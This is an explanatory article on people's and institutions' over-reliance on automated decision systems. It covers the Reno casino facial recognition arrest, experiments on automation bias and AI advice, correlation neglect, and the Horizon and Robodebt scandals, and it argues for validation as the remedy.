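# Overconfidence in automated decision systems and how validation reduces it

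## What does it mean to be overconfident in an automated decision system?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision, or recommends one that a person may accept or change. Such systems steer ships, score benefit claims, suggest diagnoses and compare faces with a watch list. Overconfidence in a system means relying on it more than its performance in a given use justifies. The problem predates current AI, and in the 1990s engineers and psychologists were already describing it in autopilots, ships' navigation and industrial control. One of the main ways to reduce overconfidence is validation, which means gathering evidence that a system does what its intended use requires.

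### A wrong match in a Reno casino

In the early hours of 17 September 2023, facial recognition software at the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, wrongly matched a customer, Jason Killinger, to a man the casino had barred months earlier for sleeping on the premises. Killinger sued the arresting officer, and his lawyer's *Complaint* (Keyser-Cooper, 2025) reconstructs the night from the officer's body-camera recording. It is one side's account, but Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino* quotes the same footage and gives a similar account.

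A security guard greeted Killinger by the barred man's first name, asked for identification, read his driving licence, apologised and backed off. Moments later, other guards handcuffed him anyway. They told the police officer who arrived, Richard Jager, that the software had returned a 100% match. Jager had the police department check the licences of Killinger and the barred man, and both came back valid. He told his supervisor by phone that Killinger might be who he claimed to be, "which I doubt because their software is pretty cool". He also doubted it because he thought Killinger was acting suspiciously. He guessed that a contact at the licensing office had supplied Killinger with a second identity, and arrested him as a "John Doe". Fingerprints taken at the jail confirmed Killinger's identity.

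Four separate things went into this arrest, and it helps to keep them apart.

The software returned a match. Facial recognition software compares two images and computes a similarity score. As the American Civil Liberties Union and the Innocence Project (which works to free wrongly convicted people) told the court, that score measures how alike two faces look, not the probability that they belong to the same person. Two different men who look alike could therefore get a score of 100%.

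According to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, the casino's security director testified that the software's false positive rate was around 10%, while a former guard swore that it was closer to half, with up to a dozen false alerts a day carrying a 100% score. The guard's figure is a recollection and may be too high. But the two estimates differ by about a factor of five, which suggests that nobody had kept a careful count, and at either rate a match needed further checking.

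Jager's remark about the software makes his belief plain enough, but that belief doesn't fully explain why he made the arrest. According to Keyser-Cooper, he also admitted that he "kinda believed" Killinger, and his supervisor favoured an arrest followed by a fingerprint check. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Jager later testified that Reno police customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses. An officer with real doubts could have made the same arrest. The guard who apologised had the same licence in front of him and let the man go.

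Killinger has settled with the casino, but his case against the city continues. Burt (2026), in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, describes how the two civil liberties groups came to support him. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years.

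### Trust, reliance and the errors that follow

Reliability is the probability that a system performs correctly, in stated conditions, over a stated period or number of cases. The machine error rate, *e*, is the share of cases in which the system's output is wrong, in a stated use. Both depend heavily on what counts as a case. Suppose 10,000 people enter a casino, one of them barred, and the software correctly flags the barred man but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. That makes one true alert and about ten false ones. Counted over visitors, *e* is about 0.1%. Counted over alerts, which are all a guard sees, it is ten in eleven, or about 91%. A vendor and a guard could therefore honestly report very different error rates for the same software.

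Over-trust is the belief that a system is more reliable than it is for the use in hand. Over-reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output when it is wrong and the person should have rejected it. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* makes a similar distinction. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Beliefs about the system influence this attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, which leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on, or may rely on one he trusts little because he is overloaded. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

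Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over other information, including contrary evidence. Axios' *In AI we trust* (2019) describes a 2016 hospital case in which a pharmacist mistakenly picked a similarly named drug from an on-screen list. A nurse noticed the discrepancy but gave the drug anyway, assuming that the electronic record was right, and the patient suffered heart and blood pressure problems. The pharmacist made the original error and the record repeated it, but the nurse showed automation bias by disregarding the contrary evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats over-trust and the use of a mental shortcut as separate possible explanations of such behaviour.

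Following wrong automated advice, as the nurse and the Reno officer did, is a commission error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. At the casino, a guard would make this error by letting a barred man walk past because no alert had come up. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Omission errors are harder for the person making them to notice, since there is no recommendation on the screen to question.

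### Misuse, disuse and matched trust

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two failures, and most later work has kept their terms. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or under-using automation that would have helped. They used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without properly considering the effects on the people who still work alongside it. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse.

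False alarms are a common cause of disuse in their account, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. The casino example above shows the same problem. When only one visitor in 10,000 is barred, false flags far outnumber true ones even if the rate of false flags is small. Axios gives the example of a pipeline that spilled nearly a million gallons of crude oil into Michigan wetlands and rivers in 2010, after operators had repeatedly ignored critical alarms because earlier ones had been false. Misuse and disuse can occur in the same kind of workplace, and Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) note in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, that operators often do both.

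Lee and See propose that people's trust in a system should match what it can do. Their graph plots the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. They call trust calibrated when it lies on the diagonal, where it equals capability. Points above the diagonal are over-trust, which can lead to misuse, and points below it are distrust, which can lead to disuse. Telling people to trust a system less is therefore not a general remedy.

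Besides being calibrated on average, trust needs resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts a poor system about as much as an excellent one has low resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the system, or the system's condition at a particular moment.

A hypothetical example shows why specificity matters. A benefits office uses software that recommends granting or refusing each claim, and a caseworker makes the final decision. In a sample of 100 claims, the software gets 90 right and 10 wrong, so *e* is 10%. Employees made 80 of the claims, with 2 errors among them, and self-employed people made the other 20, with 8 errors. A caseworker who believes the software is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated over the whole sample. But she trusts it too little on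 employees' claims, where it is right 97.5% of the time, and far too much on self-employed people's claims, where it is right 60% of the time.

Overconfidence is harder to avoid with general-purpose AI because one system serves so many functions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged". In 2025, leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, but when the report came out in February 2026 they still struggled with tasks such as counting the objects in an image. Seeing a system do a difficult task is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the system can do an easy one.

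### What an acceptance rate leaves out

How often people accept software's recommendations is not enough to show whether they rely on it too much. Two caseworkers could review the same 100 claims and each accept 90 of the recommendations, yet only one of them might be over-relying on the software.

| | Caseworker accepts | Caseworker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right (90 claims)** | Correct acceptance: Marta 90, Paul 81 | Under-reliance: Marta 0, Paul 9 |
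| **Recommendation wrong (10 claims)** | Over-reliance: Marta 0, Paul 9 | Correct rejection: Marta 10, Paul 1 |

Marta and Paul have the same acceptance rate, but Marta has caught every error, while Paul has let nine of the ten through. The acceptance rate of wrong advice, *a*, measures this difference. It is the share of wrong outputs that the people checking them let through, so *a* is 0 for Marta and 9 out of 10 for Paul.

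Paul accepts nine in ten of the right recommendations and nine in ten of the wrong ones, as he would on average if he picked nine in ten of all recommendations at random. His review does harm. Each recommendation is either to grant or to refuse, so rejecting a right one produces a wrong decision. He ends with 82 correct decisions, from accepting 81 right recommendations and rejecting 1 wrong one. He would have had 90 if he had accepted every recommendation, and Marta has 100.

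In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 papers on how people use AI advice and found eight that reported how often participants agreed with the AI. They point out that agreement doesn't show whether the reliance was appropriate, because that depends on what people do when the advice is right and when it is wrong. They adopt an earlier definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, an ability that Marta has but Paul shows no sign of having.

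The four cells also don't capture what the person would have decided alone. Suppose Paul reads a claim, reaches the wrong conclusion, and then sees the software recommend the same thing. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, his final decision counts as over-reliance because he accepted wrong advice. Under the "appropriateness" view, which other researchers introduced in 2023, it doesn't count, because he had already made the same decision. That view covers only cases where the person's first decision and the advice differ in correctness. In those cases, the person errs by giving up a right decision for bad advice or by keeping a wrong one despite good advice.

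Which view is better seems to depend on the purpose. An office should count all nine of the errors Paul accepted if it wants to know how many bad decisions reach claimants. To find out how many of those errors the software caused, it has to subtract the ones he would have made without the software, which is possible only if caseworkers record their own decision before they see the recommendation. Of the 22 papers, 20 used a two-step procedure of this kind.

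### Closing the gap

Nobody can know any of these figures without checking the software's outputs against the truth, and the type of check matters. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, while validation means checking whether it does what its intended use requires. Suppose a casino's specification requires the system to raise an alert whenever the similarity score passes a set threshold. Software that always does this passes verification, yet it would still have raised an alert on Killinger if his score was high enough. Validation would measure how often the people it flags among the casino's actual visitors are the people on the list. When a buyer hears that a system "passed its tests", those tests may have covered only verification.

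On Lee and See's graph, a point above the diagonal can return to it by moving right, as the system improves, or down, as people learn how good the system is. Suppose the staff of the benefits office believe that the software is right 99 times in 100, when it is right 90 times. Either its developers must find and remove most of the faults, or the staff must lower their estimate by nine points. Validation can help with both, since it finds faults for the developers and gives the staff a measured accuracy figure. The developers still have to make the repairs, and the figure has to reach the people who make the decisions and change what they do. Jager offers a small example of trust moving down. After a training session on facial recognition, he said that he would not make the same decision again, though as an officer facing a lawsuit he had a strong reason to say so.

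A third route is to limit the damage from misplaced trust without changing how much people trust the system. In Reno, the fingerprint check settled who Killinger was. The prosecution still went ahead until a lawyer in the city prosecutor's office could not confirm the match and passed the file to a detective, who looked at footage of the barred man and saw a different person. These checks worked, but only after Killinger had been handcuffed and jailed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses three case studies to argue that a "human-in-the-loop", a person who must approve what the system proposes, cannot prevent every accident, and that organisations therefore need both technical and human fail-safes.

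## Why do users come to rely on automated advice too much?

A person who has to approve a system's output can stop an error only if she notices it and acts on it. People fail to do this for several reasons, not all of which involve overestimating the system. Some of these reasons appeared in experiments on automation more than thirty years ago, and others only in recent work with chatbots.

### Attention moves away from a monitor that rarely fails

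Operators usually have other work to do. Someone who steers a vehicle while an automated system monitors the engine can check that system only by looking away from the steering. If the system has worked all morning, checking it less often is a sensible use of limited attention. But the operator is then likely to be looking elsewhere when the system fails, and so to make an omission error.

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, operators were substantially worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant. The researchers called this automation-induced "complacency" and presented their results as the first empirical evidence of its effect on performance. But when monitoring was the operators' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability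 varied.

That last result matters most for anyone who designs a human check. People working with steady automation were still just as able to spot failures, but it seems to have affected how they divided their attention, which made a difference only when another task competed for it. A reviewer who does well in a trial where reviewing is her only task may therefore do much worse at a desk with a ringing phone and a queue of claimants.

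### What a run of successes teaches

People also learn how far to trust a system from their own experience with it, but a short period of use reveals little about rare errors. In the hypothetical benefits office, the software gets 90 claims in 100 right. If errors occur at random, the chance that the first ten recommendations a new caseworker sees are all correct is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

If a user's first 20 claims all come from employees, where the software errs on 2.5% of claims, there is about a 60% chance that she will see no errors. She may then trust the software on self-employed people's claims, where it is wrong 40% of the time. Rarer errors are even harder to learn about. If a system errs once in a thousand cases, about nine users in ten will see no error in their first hundred cases, so they can't tell it from a flawless system.

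All this assumes that she finds out about each error. If she accepts a wrong refusal and the claimant never appeals, she has no way to tell it from a correct one. When she checks less, she notices fewer errors, so the software seems more reliable to her.

The order in which people see a system's successes and errors also matters. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which seeing a system's strengths before its weaknesses led people to rely on it more and make more errors. It also cites 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people turn against algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithms outperform humans overall. Early results can therefore lead users to rely on a system too much or too little, even though those results are weak evidence of its actual error rate.

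### Rejecting advice takes more work than accepting it

In many workplaces, a person can accept a recommendation with one click but has to justify rejecting it. Beck and colleagues tested how this affects reviewers in a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who had to extract greenhouse gas emissions figures from tables in company reports. Participants saw ten suggested figures labelled as coming from an AI system, though the researchers controlled which were right. The researchers varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, whether participants who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether accurate work earned a bonus. A week before the task, participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation.

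In a study by Beck and colleagues, requiring participants to supply corrections made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation relied on it too much. Offering a bonus had no consistent effect. Beck and colleagues do not highlight first impressions as a pattern.

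The evidence on effort is stronger than the evidence on attitudes. Participants were randomly assigned to make corrections or not, so the groups should have started with similar opinions of AI, and the extra work must have caused the difference. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so people who like automation may also differ from sceptics in other ways, such as how carefully they read tables.

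Reviewers spend time finding errors as well as correcting them. Suppose a caseworker needs ten minutes to check a claim fully. If 10 of 100 claims contain errors, checking them all takes 1,000 minutes, or 100 minutes per error found. If the developers cut the error rate to 1%, she spends 1,000 minutes per error found, and 99 of every 100 checks find nothing. As the software improves, the same amount of checking finds fewer errors, even though the remaining errors do just as much harm to the people they affect.

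### A ready answer in place of "I don't know"

A caseworker who is unsure about a claim can set it aside or ask a colleague. AI assistants give fluent answers to almost any question, and seeing such an answer may make her feel she knows enough to decide. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, looked for this effect in five experiments with 3,132 people.

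All participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films, and they could decline to answer any of them. Some could get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model. The researchers chose the questions because this model almost always got them wrong. For example, Monica drives a blue Toyota Aygo in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but the model named a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car reflected her practical nature.

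In the first experiment, participants could query the model live, but about 10% of requests failed, so the researchers showed recorded wrong answers in the other four. In the last three experiments, half the participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In experiments 3 and 4, these participants saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question. In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically.

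| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
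| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every comparison, access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. Across the last three experiments, participants with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. But their confidence rose. In Experiment 2, where participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, the average without stakes was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

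In the no-stakes part of experiment 3, people without AI declined 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. With AI, they declined 2%, got 11% right and got 87% wrong. Most of the increase in wrong answers, 30 of 47 percentage points, corresponds to questions that people would otherwise have declined. The other 17 points correspond to questions they would otherwise have got right. A study that recorded only right and wrong answers would have missed the shift from declining to answering.

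Financial stakes reduced overreliance somewhat. With money at stake, participants asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in experiment 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in experiment 3. In all three experiments with stakes, people who had AI got more answers right when money was involved, although the advice was the same. They also declined more often in experiments 3 and 4, but still far less than people without AI. Where stakes raised the rate of declining, they raised it by similar amounts with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a smaller increase with AI.

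This seems to conflict with Beck and colleagues' experiment, in which a bonus made no consistent difference. The results may differ because participants in the film task lost money for wrong answers and could avoid the loss by declining, whereas a bonus only rewards good work. The tasks were also so different that the contrast may mean little.

The experiments can't show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions that the model would get wrong. When they tried the questions on three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on Monica's car but were often right on the rest. People with a mostly accurate assistant will usually do better by answering than by declining. Nobody has tested whether they would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree with such an assistant. The experiments also used only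 one kind of question and small sums of money, and did not record whether people looked things up elsewhere. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, which includes an interview with Capraro, notes that the paper has not been peer reviewed.

The experiments also don't establish that fluency is to blame. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who has mostly had good answers from chatbots could reasonably expect another one, and would have little reason to say "I don't know". That would still be over-trust, but it need not involve any change in how sure they must feel before answering. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary how fluent the advice was, or ask participants how often they expected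 it to be right. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether the cause is trust, committing to an answer seeming less risky, or fluency cutting doubt short.

Research on "cognitive surrender" fills part of this gap because it also tested accurate advice. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied whether the AI was right, and people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people did better when the AI was correct. Relying on the AI helped or harmed people depending on the advice, so the error rate in actual use matters a great deal.

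### Agreement that adds no evidence

A caseworker naturally feels surer of a conclusion when the software reaches it too. Whether she should depends on what evidence each of them used. If both relied on the same mistyped income figure, their agreement is not evidence that the figure is right. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a person with this bias as mistaking agreement between sources for independent corroboration.

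Caseworkers can become overconfident by counting the same evidence twice, once in their own judgment and again in the software's advice. Suppose a claim is as likely to be valid as not before anyone looks at it, and the caseworker's evidence then makes the odds 3 to 1 in its favour, a probability of 75%. The software's evidence, taken alone, also gives odds of 3 to 1. If the two sets of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 9 to 1, or 90%. If they are the same evidence, the odds are still 3 to 1, and the caseworker should be 75% sure rather than 90%.

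Correlation neglect can also make decisions worse. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), models evidence as a set of separate cues. For example, a caseworker might have ten equally informative cues about a claim, five of which the software also uses. If she treats the software's conclusion as new evidence, she counts those five cues twice. Under the model's assumptions, she becomes much more certain, but she is only as accurate as someone who weighs nine cues properly, which is slightly worse than if she had used her own ten cues without the software.

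The general result depends on the overlap, λ, which is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, and on capability, which measures how informative each party's evidence is. If a person ignores the overlap completely but otherwise gives the AI full weight, advice lowers her accuracy when λ is above one half and the AI's capability is below (2λ − 1) times her own. At an overlap of 0.9, she does better alone if the AI has less than 80% of her capability, and the AI does better alone if it has more than about 107%. They do best as a team only in the narrow range between. Improving a very weak AI can make her less accurate at first, because it gives her more evidence to count twice.

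The theory predicts over-reliance, but the data in the same paper mostly show under-reliance. Kong and colleagues analysed an existing experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, saw an answer from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% across the 2,199 pairs of answers they used. Yet people gave the AI's advice only about a quarter of the weight that would be rational under the paper's theoretical model. With GPT-4o, people reached 85% accuracy, while the AI alone would have scored 88%. A simulated rule that weighted GPT-4o's advice better gained 2.6 percentage points, but the same kind of rule did worse than people did with Llama-3.1-8b.

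Complete correlation neglect did not fit the data either. The overlap was so small, about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b, that it is unclear how much of it people noticed. Kong and colleagues cite evidence for the bias from experiments on how people form beliefs, but their own data can't show that it caused over-reliance on AI. This is easy to miss in the publicity about the work. In Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), one of the researchers, Amine Bennouna, compares the effect to an echo chamber, though the article also mentions that participants used the AI less than they should have.

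Other studies have found the same reluctance. In an interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes two experiments, one with fact-checkers and one with over 225 radiologists, in which both groups gave AI predictions too little weight. The fact-checkers overrated their own information, while the radiologists mostly acted as if the AI was less accurate than it was.

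People under-used AI in these studies but surrendered to it in the film experiments. One plausible explanation is that radiologists and fact-checkers had training and evidence of their own to weigh against the advice, while the film experiments asked about details that few people remember, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. People may rely on a system most when they know least, which is also when they are least able to notice its errors. No single experiment here tests that. A low average weight on advice also doesn't rule out over-reliance, since someone can reject a lot of good advice and still accept bad advice that they can't judge.

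### Excess trust or a mental shortcut?

Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias. One explanation is that people trust the system too much, and follow wrong advice because they think it is more reliable than it is or a better judge than they are. Another is that following the advice is a mental shortcut, which people may take to save effort even when they have a fair idea of the system's faults. Bengio and colleagues say that one reason people follow bad advice is that they see the machine as superior, but they also call a preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias, citing the 2,784-person experiment.

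That experiment is good evidence that people can use advice as a shortcut without trusting it more. When corrections took more work, participants accepted more of the wrong suggestions, even though they had learned nothing new about how accurate the suggestions were. The film experiments support the same conclusion, since the money changed how people used the advice without giving them any new information about its quality. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which found that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance.

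Defenders of the trust account can reply that nobody relies on a system they know is broken just to save effort, so some trust must come first. They can also point to the attitudes in Beck and colleagues' experiment, and to the film participants' confidence, which stayed at about 74 out of 100 even with money at stake. People who doubted the advice and followed it only to save effort should have reported less confidence.

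Using automated advice as a shortcut requires some trust, but not excess trust. Suppose a caseworker knows that her software is wrong on 10 claims in 100, but accepts all its decisions because she has no time to check them. Her trust matches the software's average accuracy, but she lets all 10 errors through. She over-relies on the software without over-trusting it, and this may be the best she can do in the time she has.

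The right remedy depends on why caseworkers accept the software's advice. If they think it is nearly always right, more time won't help because they see nothing to look for. The office should correct that belief by giving them measured error rates for each type of claim and showing them cases that the software got wrong. If they know the error rate and accept everything anyway, they may have no time to use better figures, so the office has to change the work by allowing time for checks, making a rejection as quick to record as an acceptance, or sending only the riskiest claims for full review.

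Correlation neglect needs a different remedy, because a person can know exactly how accurate the software is and still count its agreement as new evidence when it relied on information she already had. She also needs to know what information it used. Kong and colleagues also suggest training AI to supply what people lack instead of repeating what they know. Their model implies that when the overlap in information is high and the AI is weak, a person who ignores the overlap does better if she trusts the AI too little, because her distrust offsets some of the double counting. Calibrating her trust without also correcting the neglect could therefore make her decisions worse.

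An office can get some idea of which problem it has by asking its caseworkers how often they think the software is wrong about employees and how often about self-employed people, then comparing their answers with the measured error rates. If caseworkers say it is wrong on one self-employed claim in a hundred and the true figure is 40, they have a false belief that the office can correct. If they say 40 and still let most of the errors through, the office should look at their workload and at how hard it is to reject a recommendation.

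## How do institutions come to over-trust a system?

An institution over-trusts a system when its commitments depend on the system being more reliable than it is in that use. These commitments might include a contract, a savings target, a staffing plan or a standard letter telling people what they owe. The institution's trust lies in these commitments rather than in a single opinion that new evidence could change. It can therefore rely on the system too much even when many of its staff doubt it, because a caseworker with private doubts still has to send the letters.

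The commitments often start with the purchase. Suppose the firm that sells the benefits office its software has tested it only on employees' claims, and truthfully reports that it is right 97.5% of the time. If the office applies that figure to all its claims, it will expect two or three errors in every 100 and get ten. It then commits to the expected savings by cutting caseworkers' time for each claim from ten minutes to one.

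A full check still takes ten minutes, so a caseworker can now check only 10 claims in 100. If she picks them at random, they will contain one of the ten errors on average. The acceptance rate of wrong advice, *a*, will then be about 90%, even if she catches every error in the claims she checks. If she picks all ten from self-employed people's claims, where the software errs most, she will find four errors on average and *a* will be about 60%. In both cases, she approves most of the wrong decisions without having examined them.

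Some of the people who receive wrong decisions will complain. A manager who has promised savings from the system has a reason to blame the complaints on claimants' mistakes. If claimants then have to prove that the software was wrong, its decisions about those who can't will appear correct. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, although in the British and Australian cases that follow, some officials knew of the problem years before the public did.

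### Horizon and the missing money

The state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system, in its UK branches in about September 1999. Fujitsu and a company it later absorbed developed the software. Many branches belong to postmasters, who work under contract, and the Post Office held them liable for losses. If a branch held less cash than Horizon recorded, the Post Office could demand the difference from the postmaster.

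Some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could produce false data, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by Sir Wyn Williams. Bugs sometimes made it show losses or gains that had never happened. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they got the system. Williams is satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known about the errors. Yet until the first version of Horizon was retired in 2010, the Post Office maintained what he calls "the fiction that its data was always accurate". It also resisted complaints about the second version, which had similar faults.

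"Knew or should have known" covers two different situations, and Williams has left the supporting evidence for a later volume. Managers who should have known about the false losses but didn't were over-trusting Horizon, while those who knew were not, whatever they told the courts. Postmasters facing a demand for money would have seen no difference, because the Post Office's procedures treated the data as accurate in both cases. The difference matters for prevention because a measured error rate can correct a manager's false belief but does much less to change the behaviour of one who already knows the truth.

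Between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, the Post Office itself prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales, using Horizon data to prove that money was missing. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases, some of them later. In each case the prosecution claimed or implied that the data was wholly reliable.

The law of evidence had recently changed in the prosecutors' favour. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal court in England and Wales to show that the computer was working properly. After Parliament repealed that section with effect from April 2000, courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. It was hard for postmasters to find such evidence because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records.

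The prosecutions could also seem to confirm that Horizon was right. Williams thinks it very likely that prosecutors charged many people with both theft and false accounting. He has little doubt that lawyers advised many of them to plead guilty to false accounting, which made an immediate prison sentence less likely. When the Post Office reinstated suspended postmasters, they usually had to accept liability for the shortfall. A guilty plea or a repayment looks like proof that money was missing, but an innocent person who could not disprove the figures had good reasons to plead guilty or repay. Anyone who counted these outcomes as evidence would have become more confident in Horizon with every case the Post Office won.

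To know how far it could rely on Horizon, the Post Office needed to estimate how many of the shortfalls the system reported were false. That required tracing a sample of disputed shortfalls through the transactions without assuming that the data was right. Prosecutors instead started from the shortfall and treated dishonesty as the only explanation. Williams says it is still almost impossible to establish how many people suffered from misplaced reliance on the data.

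Williams estimates that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases that used Horizon evidence. At least 50 to 60 more were prosecuted but not convicted. The Post Office suspended thousands of postmasters, and about 10,000 people are eligible claimants in the compensation schemes. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. Williams cannot confirm the connection but considers it a real possibility.

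Postmasters formed a campaign group in 2009, and about 555 claimants took the Post Office to court. In 2019, twenty years after the rollout began, the High Court accepted their main arguments. The criminal investigation is still far from complete. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police have interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution, and need about twice as many investigators to send files to prosecutors by early 2028.

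### Robodebt and the savings that came first

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, investigated the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

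The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had for years compared the income recipients declared with the income employers reported to the tax office. When the two differed, an officer would look at the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, require the employer to give more detail. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment.

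Under Robodebt, software compared income figures and the department told the recipient to explain any mismatch online. If she didn't reply, or only confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It calculated a debt from these averages, and the department added a 10% penalty.

The government announced the scheme in its May 2015 budget, as the main part of a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year as officers had been reviewing. The savings therefore depended on keeping officers out of the process. A mismatch is not necessarily an overpayment, but officials seem to have reasoned that hundreds of thousands of mismatches meant hundreds of thousands of debts. The commission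 thought the files already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money.

Recipients now had to do the work that officers had done before. They might need payslips from up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help. To push people online, the department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters. Some letters went to people who had stopped claiming years before and moved house.

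In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have expected the software to average most recipients' income by default. By 27 January 2017 it had done so for 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme. If a person did not reply, the scheme could raise a debt without evidence that they had received the letter.

Officials had several warnings, and the response to each one allowed the scheme to continue until the last.

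| When | What officials learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw benefits policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed |
| 2015 | In pilots, about 40% of people made contact | The department launched the full online scheme in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots |
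| December 2016 to January 2017 | The media and welfare groups described demonstrably wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme and insisted that nothing had changed |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them | The department corrected those cases and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it |
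| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence | The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019 |

The department could easily have collected the most useful missing evidence, because officers had spent years obtaining detailed pay information for individual files. It could have run the averaging calculation on a few hundred of those files and counted how often the calculation produced the right debt. It also launched the website without testing the screens on users, a step it had scheduled for 2017, and consulted no outside welfare organisations.

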